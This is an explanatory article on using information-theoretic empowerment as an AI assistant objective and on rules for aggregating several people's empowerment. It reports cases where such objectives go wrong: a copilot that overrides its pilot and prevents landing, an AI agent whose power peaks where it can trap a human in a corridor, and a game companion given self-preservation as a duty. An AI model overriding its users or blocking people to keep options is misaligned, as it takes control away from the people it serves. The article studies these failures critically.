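# Combining several people's empowerment in one AI assistance objective

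## How an assistant can measure one person's options

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. It comes from information theory, and its unit is the bit. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a motive for artificial agents with no particular task. Other things being equal, such an agent goes where it has options. Since about 2020, several groups have computed empowerment for a person instead, so that an AI assistant can keep many outcomes within that person's reach without guessing which one they want. Most of this work involves only one person. When several people share an environment, the designer also has to decide how to combine their empowerment into the single number the assistant maximises, and the proposals for doing so lead to very different behaviour.

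The formal setting is reinforcement learning. At each moment the world is in some *state* (where the person stands, which doors are open, what text is on the screen). The person and the assistant pick *actions*, and the state changes, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *horizon* is the number of future steps a calculation includes. Many methods replace this fixed cutoff with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later steps less weight. A program learns by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time, and for an assistant the hard part is choosing that reward.

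### From eight doors to three bits

Take a person in state $s$ who is about to carry out a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n$, which leaves the world in state $S_{t+n}$. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, the standard introduction, define the person's empowerment as

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n}\mid s),\qquad I(A;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid A).$$

$H(S)$ is the entropy of the resulting state, which is its uncertainty in bits before the person's actions are known. $H(S\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference is the mutual information between the actions and the resulting state. Its maximum over all probability distributions on action sequences is called the channel capacity, the most information that a sender can reliably get through a noisy channel, which here is the environment.

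Suppose a person stands in a round hall with eight doors, each door always leads to its own room, and the horizon is one step. The door determines the room, so $H(S\mid A)=0$. $H(S)$ is largest when all eight rooms are equally likely, which gives the person $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment. Now suppose each door leads to its own room half the time and to the next room around the hall the other half. Then $H(S\mid A)=1$ bit, and empowerment falls to 2 bits. This is the same as having four reliable doors, because by using only every second door the person can choose among four pairs of rooms that don't overlap. If the choice of door doesn't affect the room at all, $H(S\mid A)$ equals $H(S)$ and empowerment is 0, however many rooms there are.

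When outcomes are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reliably bring about, so one more bit means twice as many outcomes. Klyubin's group first illustrated this with a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. The agent has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, and Salge and colleagues give values from 3.46 bits in the worst cell to 5.52 in the best. It can therefore reach 11 cells from the worst cell and 46 from the best.

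The maximum in the definition matters when many actions have the same effect. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If all the actions are equally probable, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (less than a tenth of a bit), as if the agent had practically no choice. The maximising distribution puts half the probability on the one action with a different effect and gives one bit, which is correct because the agent has two distinct options.

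The designer still has to choose the horizon and which features of the world count as outcomes. With a horizon of one step, somebody in a closet with walls a step away scores the same as somebody in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, every cell of the maze is reachable from every other, so all cells score $\log_2 100$ and the measure cannot rank them. In the original work, outcomes are what the agent can perceive, so being able to push a box it cannot see does not add to its empowerment. If the box becomes visible, the agent's empowerment near it goes up, although the agent can do nothing new.

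### What the person could do and what the person does

Even if the person in the hall takes the same door every day, their empowerment is still 3 bits, because empowerment measures what they could do. *Effective empowerment* measures the same influence under the way an agent actually behaves, or is assumed to behave. Here it is 0, because an action that never varies carries no information.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) use the example of a hiker to distinguish ordinary empowerment, which they call "potential", from effective empowerment. A hiker who maximises empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, since many trails start from it. A hiker who maximises effective empowerment goes down the trails, taking different ones on different occasions. Empowerment at a given spot is the highest effective empowerment that any behaviour starting there could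 achieve.

Assistants mostly use effective empowerment or some cheaper proxy, and the reason is largely practical. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and with noise the maximum takes an iterative algorithm to find. There is also a problem of data. An assistant can record what its user does. It has no record of what a more versatile person would have done in the same place. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give this second reason, and define their objective as

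$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, I(a^{H}_t;\,s^{+}\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $a^H_t$ is the human's current action, $s^+$ is the state at a random later time, and $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies that the human and the robot are really following. The robot's policy matters because it changes how much difference the human's actions make. The sum over time gives the robot credit for steering towards places where the human will have influence later on.

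The drawback of the switch is that the score now depends on the person's habits as well as their circumstances. Effective empowerment can drop because somebody has locked seven of the eight doors, or because the person has settled on a favourite door.

### Assistants for one person

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), were by their own account the first to try the idea on real users. Their assistant learns from the reward

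$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}},$$

in which the original part covers general matters such as avoiding collisions and the coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how heavily the person's empowerment weighs. The rival approach is goal inference: watch the person, guess the goal, help with that.

They compared the two on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but never sees the person's goal. Each figure comes from 100 trials with random goals, and the step counts exclude failed trials.

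| Assistant | Success, person in corner | Success, person in centre | Mean steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 99% | 100% | 6.71 |

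Goal inference works better than maximising empowerment when the list of possible goals is short and correct. When it fails, the assistant leaves a block on top of the person's true goal and the person waits beside it. The waiting gives the assistant no new evidence, so neither moves again. An assistant that maximises empowerment would move the block, because it is in the way whatever the person wants. That assistant is slower, though, because it also clears paths the person will never use.

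The last row of the table is a shortcut for continuous worlds. On the grid, Du and colleagues could sample 1,000 trajectories and take the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In a continuous world nearly every end state is distinct, so the count is uninformative. Instead, they simulate a few random trajectories from the current state and use the variance of the end points. This is closer to simpler measures of choice, such as the number or variety of future states an agent can reach, than to channel capacity. It is fast enough to run while a person plays. But variance does not distinguish the spread a person causes from the spread caused by wind, and Du and colleagues accept it only on the assumption that noise is small and about the same everywhere.

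With the proxy they trained a copilot for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people are very bad at it. Twenty participants flew 50 episodes with a copilot rewarded only for landings and 50 with one that also received the variance bonus. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second. With the bonus, the copilot learned to steady the craft without being programmed to do so. Participants agreed that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control somewhat higher with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

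Random trajectories stop being informative as the world gets more complicated, so Myers and colleagues train neural networks to represent situations as vectors. One network encodes the current state and both agents' actions, a second encodes the state and the robot's action without the human's, and a third encodes a later state. Contrastive training raises the inner product between the vectors for a situation and a state that followed it, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The inner products then approximate log-probabilities of the later state, with and without the human's action taken into account. The difference between them estimates how much the human's action changed the odds of that state, and the robot receives it as its reward.

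On the block-moving grid with two blocks, the older method did as well as the new one, which uses learned representations, and learned faster. With more blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new method still performed well. In the most cramped kitchen of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the new method scored 91, a random assistant 69 and the variance proxy 5. On a ring-shaped kitchen the gaps were small (8.4, 6.0 and 5.7). All the humans were simulated, and in Overcooked they were policies trained to imitate recorded behaviour, so the results are stronger evidence about scaling than about helping real people.

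Research on assisting real people resumed with language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses coding suggestions that begin well but run past a point where the programmer had a decision to make, leaving the programmer to clean up. Training requires only finished programs, with no ratings from users. To get these programs, the researchers had the language model Gemma 3 attempt 4,138 competition problems in place of a human programmer. They cut a program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how probable the actual continuation is. They then keep the longest stretch whose probability as a whole stays above a threshold, and fine-tune the assistant to produce that stretch and stop. The stretch can include boilerplate but usually ends before a choice of algorithm.

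An inequality links the method to effective empowerment. The mutual information between the programmer's next token (a word or piece of a word) and the later text cannot exceed the entropy of that token. The negative log probability that the language model assigns to the token gives a rough estimate of this entropy. Writing predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence over what follows, so the assistant can write it instead. The bound does not show that unpredictable tokens give the programmer much influence. Such a token may be a crucial design decision or just an odd variable name, and the method stops at both.

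In a double-blind study, 18 programmers tried this assistant and an untrained model whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens. Seventy-eight percent preferred the empowerment assistant (p = 0.015). The programmers accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted, about 10 per suggestion compared with 13. The empowerment assistant also made fewer suggestions, roughly 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Their shorter length may explain some of the preference, which a baseline matched for length would have tested. All the tasks were competitive programming problems.

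Ellis and colleagues never measure how much influence the programmer ends up with. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates this kind of influence from text, using a contrastive method similar to that of Myers and colleagues. Counting states fails on text because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states even though they mean the same thing. In small games where exact values exist, the learned estimates correlated with them at 0.80 to 0.94. However, the experiments measured the language model's own empowerment and did not involve helping anyone.

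### The copilot that would not land

The Lunar Lander copilot worked with $c_{\text{emp}}=0.001$. When Du and colleagues raised the coefficient too far, the copilot began to override the pilot and hover, and could prevent landing altogether. They attributed this to too much weight on stability. Hovering also scores higher on empowerment because a craft in the air can still end up in many places, whereas landing, the goal of the game, leaves it in one.

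Many human goals reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and thereby gives up many possible holidays; an assistant should not stand in the way. Salge and colleagues had already warned that an algorithm which maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state with little empowerment. An assistant with this objective may not only neglect such a goal but also be strong enough to stop the person from reaching it.

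Empowerment can also count options that nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case with four possible goals and three time steps. The assistant can give the person either a board of seven useless toggles or an interface through which every goal is attainable with certainty. The person can flip one toggle or none at each step, which gives eight choices per step and 9 bits over the three steps. The useful interface scores 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore picks the toggles, which puts every goal out of reach. This is a reason to measure goal-based power instead, meaning how many possible goals a person could attain and how reliably.

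Some theorems do support empowerment as a measure, under certain conditions. Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment over a long enough horizon sets a lower bound on the average reward a person obtains, provided that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Ji and colleagues prove a similar bound for empowerment in worlds with finitely many states, and then show how it can fail elsewhere. In a continuous world, a person may be able to produce infinitely many distinguishable outcomes that are too close together for the differences to help with any smooth goal. The bound is also weakest when people care about some states much more than others, as they ordinarily do, because a person can then have high empowerment and almost no ability to get what they want.

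### Other people in the corridor

Even a perfect measure of a user's options would cover only that one person. Salge and colleagues observe that when agents share an environment, their empowerment becomes "intertwined". They summarise simulations by Philippe Capdepuy and others in which each agent maximises its own empowerment. In some environments an agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's, while in others all the agents end up with a lot of it.

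Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Two people with trolleys cannot pass in a narrow corridor, a meeting room holds one meeting at a time, and a tool in one person's hand is unavailable to everyone else. The block-moving assistant of Du and colleagues would free its user by pushing a block into a neighbour's doorway as readily as into an empty corner, because its reward does not account for the neighbour. Myers and colleagues raise the question of *whom* to empower, but they assume a single human. They also point out that the same method, with the sign reversed, could be used to handicap a political opponent.

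*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) examines whether agents also conflict when their goals are unrelated. It uses a measure called POWER, the value an agent can expect from a state, averaged over many randomly drawn reward functions. Roughly, POWER is how good a position is before you know what you will want. Two agents moved in a maze of 31 cells. Harris and simonsdsuo first trained the agent representing a human, then froze its policies and trained the agent representing a powerful AI against them. They reasoned that an AI learns so much faster than a human that the human's behavior is effectively fixed by comparison.

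The two agents' rewards were independent, yet their POWER was negatively correlated across the states of the maze. The correlation was about −0.54 when both agents were short-sighted and −0.32 when both planned far ahead. The human agent's POWER was lower when the AI agent stood at a junction than when it stood in a corridor. In these runs the agents could pass through each other.

Harris and simonsdsuo then forbade the agents to occupy the same cell. For short-sighted agents this eased the conflict a little (−0.45), since both did worse side by side and better apart. For far-sighted agents it worsened the conflict, from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI agent's POWER was now highest in exactly those states where it could shut the human agent into a dead-end corridor. These numbers measure the value of positions in one small maze with a human who never adapts, not how often blocking took place. Still,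 being able to block the corridor was valuable to the AI agent even though neither agent had a goal that required the other to fail.

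## One decision for four people under sum, product, minimum and weights

In this made-up example, four people share a building, and an assistant controls its doors. A person's option count is the number of rooms they can reliably reach, which is currently 8 for everyone. The assistant can leave the doors as they are or carry out one of three plans.

- Plan 1 opens a new wing to three of the people, who can then reach 32 rooms each, and shuts the fourth person in a single room.
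- Plan 2 opens the same wing, but the fourth person loses only one room and keeps 7.
- Plan 3 gives the first person 64 rooms and shuts each of the others in one.

Person $i$ has $c_i$ options. Because the doors always work, that person's empowerment is $b_i=\log_2 c_i$ bits, which is 0 for someone with a single option. An aggregation rule combines the four people's numbers into one, and the assistant switches to a plan if the plan would raise that number. The table covers five rules: the sum of counts $\sum c_i$, the sum of bits $\sum b_i$, the product of bits $\prod b_i$, the minimum $\min b_i$, and a weighted sum $\sum w_i b_i$ with weight 3 for the fourth person and 1 for everyone else.

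| | Status quo | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option counts | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32, 32, 32, 1 | 32, 32, 32, 7 | 64, 1, 1, 1 |
| Bits | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 2.81 | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum of counts | 32 | 97 (switch) | 103 (switch) | 67 (switch) |
| Sum of bits | 12 | 15 (switch) | 17.81 (switch) | 6 (stay) |
| Product of bits | 81 | 0 (stay) | 350.9 (switch) | 0 (stay) |
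| Minimum of bits | 3 | 0 (stay) | 2.81 (stay) | 0 (stay) |
| Weighted sum of bits | 18 | 15 (stay) | 23.42 (switch) | 6 (stay) |

Each verdict comes from comparing one plan with the status quo. If all three plans were available at once, every rule except the minimum would lead to plan 2, and the minimum would leave the doors as they are. So the rules disagree most about the fourth person when the gentler plan is unavailable.

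### What a sum trades away

An assistant that maximises the sum of counts would carry out plan 3 and leave three of the four people unable to go anywhere, because the plan gives one person 64 rooms, more than the 32 that all four have between them now. Measuring in bits avoids this problem, because that person gains only 3 bits while the other three lose a total of 9.

Measuring in bits does not protect the fourth person from plan 1, though. Three people gain 2 bits each and one loses 3, so the total rises from 12 to 15. This is how a sum can lead to *sacrificing a minority*, which means accepting a severe loss of options for a few people because many others gain. Only the total matters in a sum, so enough small gains can outweigh a severe loss. In a larger building where everybody starts with 8 rooms, 18 people who gain one room each (0.17 bits) outweigh one person who loses all choice.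 If the assistant adds up room counts instead of bits, 8 such people are enough.

A sum also gives a loss the same weight wherever the loser ends up. The sum of bits drops by three whether somebody falls from 1,024 rooms to 128 or from 8 to 1. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), a survey of rules for combining individual evaluations, records the same complaint against utilitarianism, the tradition behind the sum.

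Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, which welfare economists use to test for this, an even transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one should count as an improvement if it does not reverse their order. If two people have 5 bits and 1 bit, moving one bit across leaves them with 4 and 2. The sum of bits stays at 6. The sum of counts falls from 34 to 20, so an assistant maximising it would prefer a transfer in the other direction. The product of bits rises from 5 to 8, and the minimum from 1 to 2.

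There is still a serious argument for accepting plan 1. John Harsanyi proposed in 1953 that an impartial observer should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Such an observer can expect 3.75 bits from plan 1 and only 3 from the status quo. But a very risk-averse observer may come arbitrarily close to the minimum rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. The choice therefore depends largely on how the observer feels about a one-in-four chance of being the person in the locked room.

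Under plan 1, the fourth person is known in advance to be the loser. If the assistant drew lots to choose the loser instead, the sum would still be 15 bits. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a planner who maximises an expected sum must be indifferent between a fair draw and picking the loser directly. The draw also makes the minimum rule ambiguous. Everybody expects 3.75 bits beforehand, so an assistant that maximises the lowest *expected* figure would go ahead, but somebody always ends up with 0 bits, so an assistant that takes the minimum of the actual outcomes would refuse. A designer who uses the minimum rule when outcomes are uncertain has to decide whether the assistant takes the expectation or the minimum first.

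A version of plan 1 in which the three winners compensate the fourth person by sharing their rooms is a separate plan, and the assistant should consider it on its own merits. If it is feasible, it probably looks a lot like plan 2. Under the criterion Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939, a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that if the gainers do compensate the losers, everybody gains and no special criterion is necessary, and if they don't, the mere possibility is not much consolation to the losers.

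### Two rules called "product"

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

$$\log_2(c_1c_2c_3c_4)=b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4.$$

The product of option counts therefore ranks all plans exactly as the sum of bits does. Plan 1 raises it from 4,096 to 32,768, and an assistant maximising it would lock the fourth person in. The same plan reduces the product of *bits* from 81 to 0, and an assistant maximising that product would leave the doors alone. "Multiplying everyone's empowerment" and "multiplying everyone's options" sound like the same design but lead to opposite decisions here.

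Multiplying goes back to John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over a fixed reference point. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's version, the reference point is the status quo, and the rule ranks only alternatives that improve on it for everyone. Each of the three plans leaves somebody worse off, so Nash's rule would rank none of them if today's doors were the reference point. The product of bits ranks them because it measures gains from a situation in which nobody has any choice.

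The product protects the fourth person less than the 0 in the table suggests. If plan 1 left them 2 rooms instead of 1, the bits would be 5, 5, 5 and 1, the product would be 125, and the assistant would go ahead with the plan. No number of gainers can outweigh a fall to zero bits, but above zero the product trades people off much as a sum does. For example, 20 people going from 8 rooms to 9 are enough to outweigh one person's fall from 8 rooms to 2.

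Under the product, if one person is permanently shut in and has zero empowerment, every plan scores 0, and the assistant has no reason to prefer opening the new wing to leaving it closed. Negative values are worse, because multiplying two of them gives a positive number. The measure of human power in Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, can fall below zero for a person with very little control.

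### Weights for a person or for a position

If the fourth person has weight $w$ and the others weight 1, the status quo scores $9+3w$ and plan 1 scores 15, so the assistant rejects plan 1 when $w$ is above 2. It still accepts plan 2 until $w$ reaches about 31, so in this example a wide range of weights blocks the lock-in but allows the new wing.

Harsanyi also gave a well-known argument for weighted sums. In 1955 he showed that a planner who maximises expected social welfare, and who respects people's own preferences about risky prospects, must be maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. His result does not determine the weights, and to set them in the building, the designer has to know beforehand who will need protecting. If the fourth person still has weight 3, a mirror image of plan 1 that locks in the *first* person and gives everybody else 32 rooms scores 25 against 18 for the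 status quo, a larger margin than equal weights would give.

One can attach the weights to positions in a ranking from worst-off to best-off, instead of to particular people. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this weighted rank utilitarianism when the lowest position gets the largest weight. With weight 3 on the lowest position, the assistant rejects plan 1 no matter whom it locks in. Equal weights for all positions give the plain sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest position gives the minimum.

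Either form is still a sum, so gains to enough people can still outweigh one person's loss. One person's loss of 3 bits now counts as 9, but five people who each go from 8 rooms to 32 gain 2 bits each, for a larger total of 10.

### The minimum and three ways to get stuck

The minimum rule, or maximin, compares plans only by how the worst-off person fares under each. Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed it in 1966 and John Rawls in 1971. Economists usually apply it to utility, but Rawls applied it to primary goods, meaning basic liberties and other things that every rational person presumably wants. A person's range of options is arguably more like a primary good than utility is, so there is some precedent for applying the rule to empowerment.

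If some alternative leaves everybody with something, nobody can lose everything under this rule while others gain. The drawback is *gridlock*, where a rule blocks useful actions, or fails to rank them, because of how it treats one person's position. Gridlock can happen in three different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

#### A small loss vetoes large gains

Plan 2 quadruples the options of three people and takes one room out of eight from the fourth. The minimum falls from 3 bits to 2.81, so the assistant refuses. It would still refuse if the wing had a million rooms or a thousand people stood to benefit. Absolute priority for the worst-off person can also make the assistant act. If one person had 8 rooms and a thousand others had 1,024 each, it would carry out a plan that gave the one person a ninth room and cut everyone else to 9, because that would raise the minimum.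 d'Aspremont and Gevers note that critics have long held this priority against the rule.

#### One person cannot be helped

Suppose the fourth person can reach 2 rooms whatever the assistant does, because the assistant does not control the remaining doors on their corridor. If the other three can reach 8 rooms each, the minimum is 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit if the assistant opens the new wing to them, and also if it locks them down to 2 rooms each. The rule therefore gives the assistant no reason to open the wing or to avoid the lockdown, and an assistant that learns from reward receives the same reward in all three cases.

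#### Nobody may lose, and every action costs somebody something

A designer worried about sacrifice might replace aggregation with a hard constraint that forbids any action that reduces anyone's options. In the building, this rules out all three plans, so the assistant keeps the doors as they are. That is merely cautious while the doors can stay that way. But if renovation makes the present layout impossible and plans 1, 2 and 3 are the only alternatives, the assistant has no permitted action.

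Welfare economics has the same difficulty with the Pareto principle, which counts a change as an improvement only if it benefits everybody concerned. Most public policies hurt some group, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, so the principle gives no guidance on them. Constraining the total instead of each individual may still leave the AI with no permitted action. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) mention requiring that aggregate human power never decrease, but warn that this might be impossible to satisfy. The designer then needs a fallback for choosing among forbidden actions, and that fallback requires an aggregation rule.

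#### What leximin repairs

Defenders of the minimum usually reply with *leximin*, a name coined by Amartya Sen. Leximin ranks plans by how well off the worst-off person is, and breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. This works when one person cannot be helped. With counts of (8, 8, 8, 2) and (32, 32, 32, 2), the lowest values tie at 2 and the next lowest are 8 and 32, so the assistant opens the wing. Leximin also ranks both plans above (2, 2, 2, 2), so it no longer allows the assistant to lock anybody down.

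Leximin doesn't remove the veto. Under plan 2 the worst-off person has 7 rooms instead of 8, and leximin decides on that difference without considering the other three people. It doesn't fix the nobody-may-lose constraint either, because it can only rank the actions that the constraint permits. If leximin replaced the constraint, it would at least always choose an action, and in the renovation case it would choose plan 2, which seems right.

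Leximin is also hard to use in practice, because it only orders plans, while a program that learns from reward needs a number. If option counts are whole numbers below 100, writing them from lowest to highest with two digits each gives such a number. The situation with one person stuck at 2 rooms becomes 02080808, and opening the wing makes it 02323232, which is larger and so ranks higher. For quantities that vary continuously, no function can turn the leximin ordering into a single number. An assistant that estimates empowerment with a neural network will also almost never find two values exactly equal, so it would seldom get as far as comparing the second-worst-off person, and an error in the third decimal place for the worst-off could determine which plan it chooses.

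### Rules between the sum and the minimum

One can move gradually from the sum to the minimum. The isoelastic family of rules does it with a single parameter α:

$$M_\alpha=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i^{\,\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses this family to combine the rewards that several parties get from an AI system trained on their feedback. Work on multi-principal assistance games also combines rewards instead of options, but the same formula works for option counts. When α = 1, it gives the average count, which ranks plans the same way as the sum of counts. As α approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks plans the same way as the sum of bits. As α goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum.

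In the building, the assistant rejects plan 1 when α is below about −0.39, but rejects plan 2 only when α is below about −10.4. Between these values, it refuses to lock the fourth person in but agrees to take one of their eight rooms for the sake of the new wing. Unlike weights attached to named people, an α in this range works regardless of who the loser is. Heitzig and Potham's fairness-based formula also corresponds to negative values of α when outcomes are certain.

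All of these intermediate settings still allow one person to be sacrificed for many others. At α = −1, it takes 64 people gaining one room each to outweigh one person's fall from 8 rooms to 1, compared with 18 people under the sum of bits. A city has more than 64 people, so an objective covering a whole city could still favor that trade.

This problem extends beyond one family of formulas. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) begins with the question of whether a tiny gain to sufficiently many well-off people can ever justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. Anyone who answers no and also accepts replication invariance (roughly, that replacing every person with the same number of identical copies should not change the verdict) has to accept maximin, even when a tiny gain for the worst-off requires large sacrifices from any number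 of others.

So if a designer wants a rule under which slight benefits to others, however many they are, can't outweigh the interests of a person in a locked room, the theorem pushes them towards an assistant that refuses plan 2. The designer can avoid this by giving up replication invariance, but then the treatment of the worst-off depends on how many people there are. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne look for theories that give the worse-off some priority without making it absolute. Utilitarianism gives the worse-off no priority, and leximin lets even a very small benefit to them override very large benefits to others.

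The theorem may matter less than it seems to for an assistant in an actual building. With only four people, the crowd case never arises, and a moderately negative α handles all three plans sensibly. But the crowd case is normal for a system that affects millions of people slightly and a few badly.

### When the verdict depends on the units

The minimum favours the same plan whether the assistant uses counts or bits, because more rooms always means more bits. For a sum, the choice matters a great deal, as plan 3 showed. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, criticise the standard framework for not distinguishing a real change in people's well-being from a change in the scale used to measure it. For empowerment, the scale depends on the horizon and outcomes the designer chooses, so those choices can alter the decision even when nothing in the building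 has changed.

Suppose each person has two lamps that they can switch on or off wherever they are, and the designer includes them in the option count. Everybody's option count is then four times as large under every plan, which adds 2 bits per person. The sum of bits still favours plan 1 by 3 bits, and the minimum still rules it out. But the product of bits now favours plan 1, which scores $7^3\times 2=686$ against $5^4=625$ for the status quo. An assistant that maximises the product would therefore lock the fourth person in, leaving them control of only the two lamps.

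The sum of bits has a different weakness, which is that it gives more weight to people who are tracked for longer. Suppose the assistant records which rooms the fourth person visits on two successive days, but tracks the other three for only one. With 8 rooms available there are 64 possible pairs, so the fourth person now has 6 bits instead of 3. If shut in a single room, they still have 0. The status quo and plan 1 both score 15. Doubling the period has the same effect as giving this person a weight of 2, and with a third day the assistant would reject plan 1. The product of bits avoids this problem because doubling one person's bits doubles the score of every plan.

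A sum generally requires units that are comparable between people, while the minimum requires comparable levels, as d'Aspremont and Gevers set out. The product of bits doesn't need common units but does need a common zero. Everyone's empowerment is nominally measured in the same unit, the bit, so it is easy to overlook that using a longer horizon for one person, or describing their surroundings in finer detail, acts as a weight.

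One possible fix is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's values so that their worst available plan scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds them up. This cancels the effect of recording one person for longer, but it does not protect that person, because plan 1 scores higher than the status quo (2.67 against 2.2). The result also depends on which other plans are available. Kenneth Arrow objected that adding an alternative everybody considers the worst can change the ranking at the top.

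## A game companion that weighs the player's empowerment against its own

In the building, the total never included the assistant's own options, but earlier work on game characters did count them. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) controlled a player's companion in a computer game with a weighted sum that included the companion's own empowerment. Developers mostly script NPCs (non-player characters, which the program controls) by hand, and the scripts tend to fail in situations the developers didn't foresee. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that needs no script and no list of the player's goals. They gave it three duties: keep the player able to play, support the player without getting in the way, and preserve itself so that it can go on helping.

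### Three terms and three weights

On its turn, the companion takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^P\mid a]+\alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^C\mid a]+\alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^T\mid a].$$

This rule is called *coupled empowerment maximisation*. $\mathfrak{E}^P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}^C$ is the companion's own. $\mathfrak{E}^T$ is *transfer empowerment*, the channel capacity from one agent's actions to what another agent later perceives, in this case from the companion's actions to the player's perceptions. It is zero wherever the companion can't affect what the player perceives, so it keeps the companion in places where it can. Those places may be far from the player, since a character that can unlock doors from a distant terminal may be most useful there.

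Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights $\alpha_P=0.5$, $\alpha_C=0.2$ and $\alpha_T=0.3$ by experimenting. The player's weight is highest because protecting the player is the companion's first duty. The companion cannot know what the player will do next, so it treats all the player's actions as equally likely and uses the expected value of each term. The horizon is two actions.

### What the companion does in the dungeon

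The test game is a small dungeon crawler in which the player crosses rooms and corridors, fights enemies and tries to reach a goal. In each round the player acts first, then the companion, then the enemies. A character can take a step, shoot in the direction it faces, or wait. Enemies always chase or shoot the nearest character that is not an enemy. The player and the companion each perceive their own position, orientation and health, as well as other characters up to two cells away.

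In the first scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player. A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion kills the enemy whenever $\alpha_P$ is above zero, whatever the other two weights are. At $\alpha_P=0$ it does nothing for the player, because the companion's own empowerment doesn't depend on what the player perceives.

However, the companion protected the player only when its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health. Game characters usually move and shoot equally well until they run out of health, so a shot that wounds the player without killing them doesn't change what they can do within two steps. The solution was to make actions fail more often as health drops, so that a character with half its health left fails at half of its actions. In the hall with eight doors, a person whose chosen door stays shut half the time has 1.5 bits of empowerment instead of 3. A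 wound then lowers empowerment immediately, and the companion prevents wounds as well as deaths.

The second scenario has two rooms and a narrow corridor. The companion has few options in the corridor, so if it maximised only its own empowerment, it would stay in the middle of the first room while the player walked away. With the other weights at their defaults, it follows the player when $\alpha_T$ is at least 0.3. Leaving the player's empowerment aside, the companion enters the corridor if the transfer empowerment it would lose by staying is more than two-thirds of its own empowerment that it would lose by entering.

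The terms can conflict when the companion is close to the player. Standing directly in front of the player blocked a path and lowered the player's empowerment, so the companion preferred the cells diagonal to the player. It also tended to flee from the player's line of fire, because its model treated the player as equally likely to shoot it as to take any other action. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" function that excludes from the companion's predictions any player action likely to reduce its empowerment to zero. They consider an assumption of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour, whereas a longer horizon could replace the health fix.

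Finally, enemies threaten both characters at once. If the shot would only wound the player, the companion first escapes danger, lets the player be hit, and then kills the player's attacker. If the player has one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself, both at the default weights and at higher values of $\alpha_P$.

### The same weights with a stronger companion

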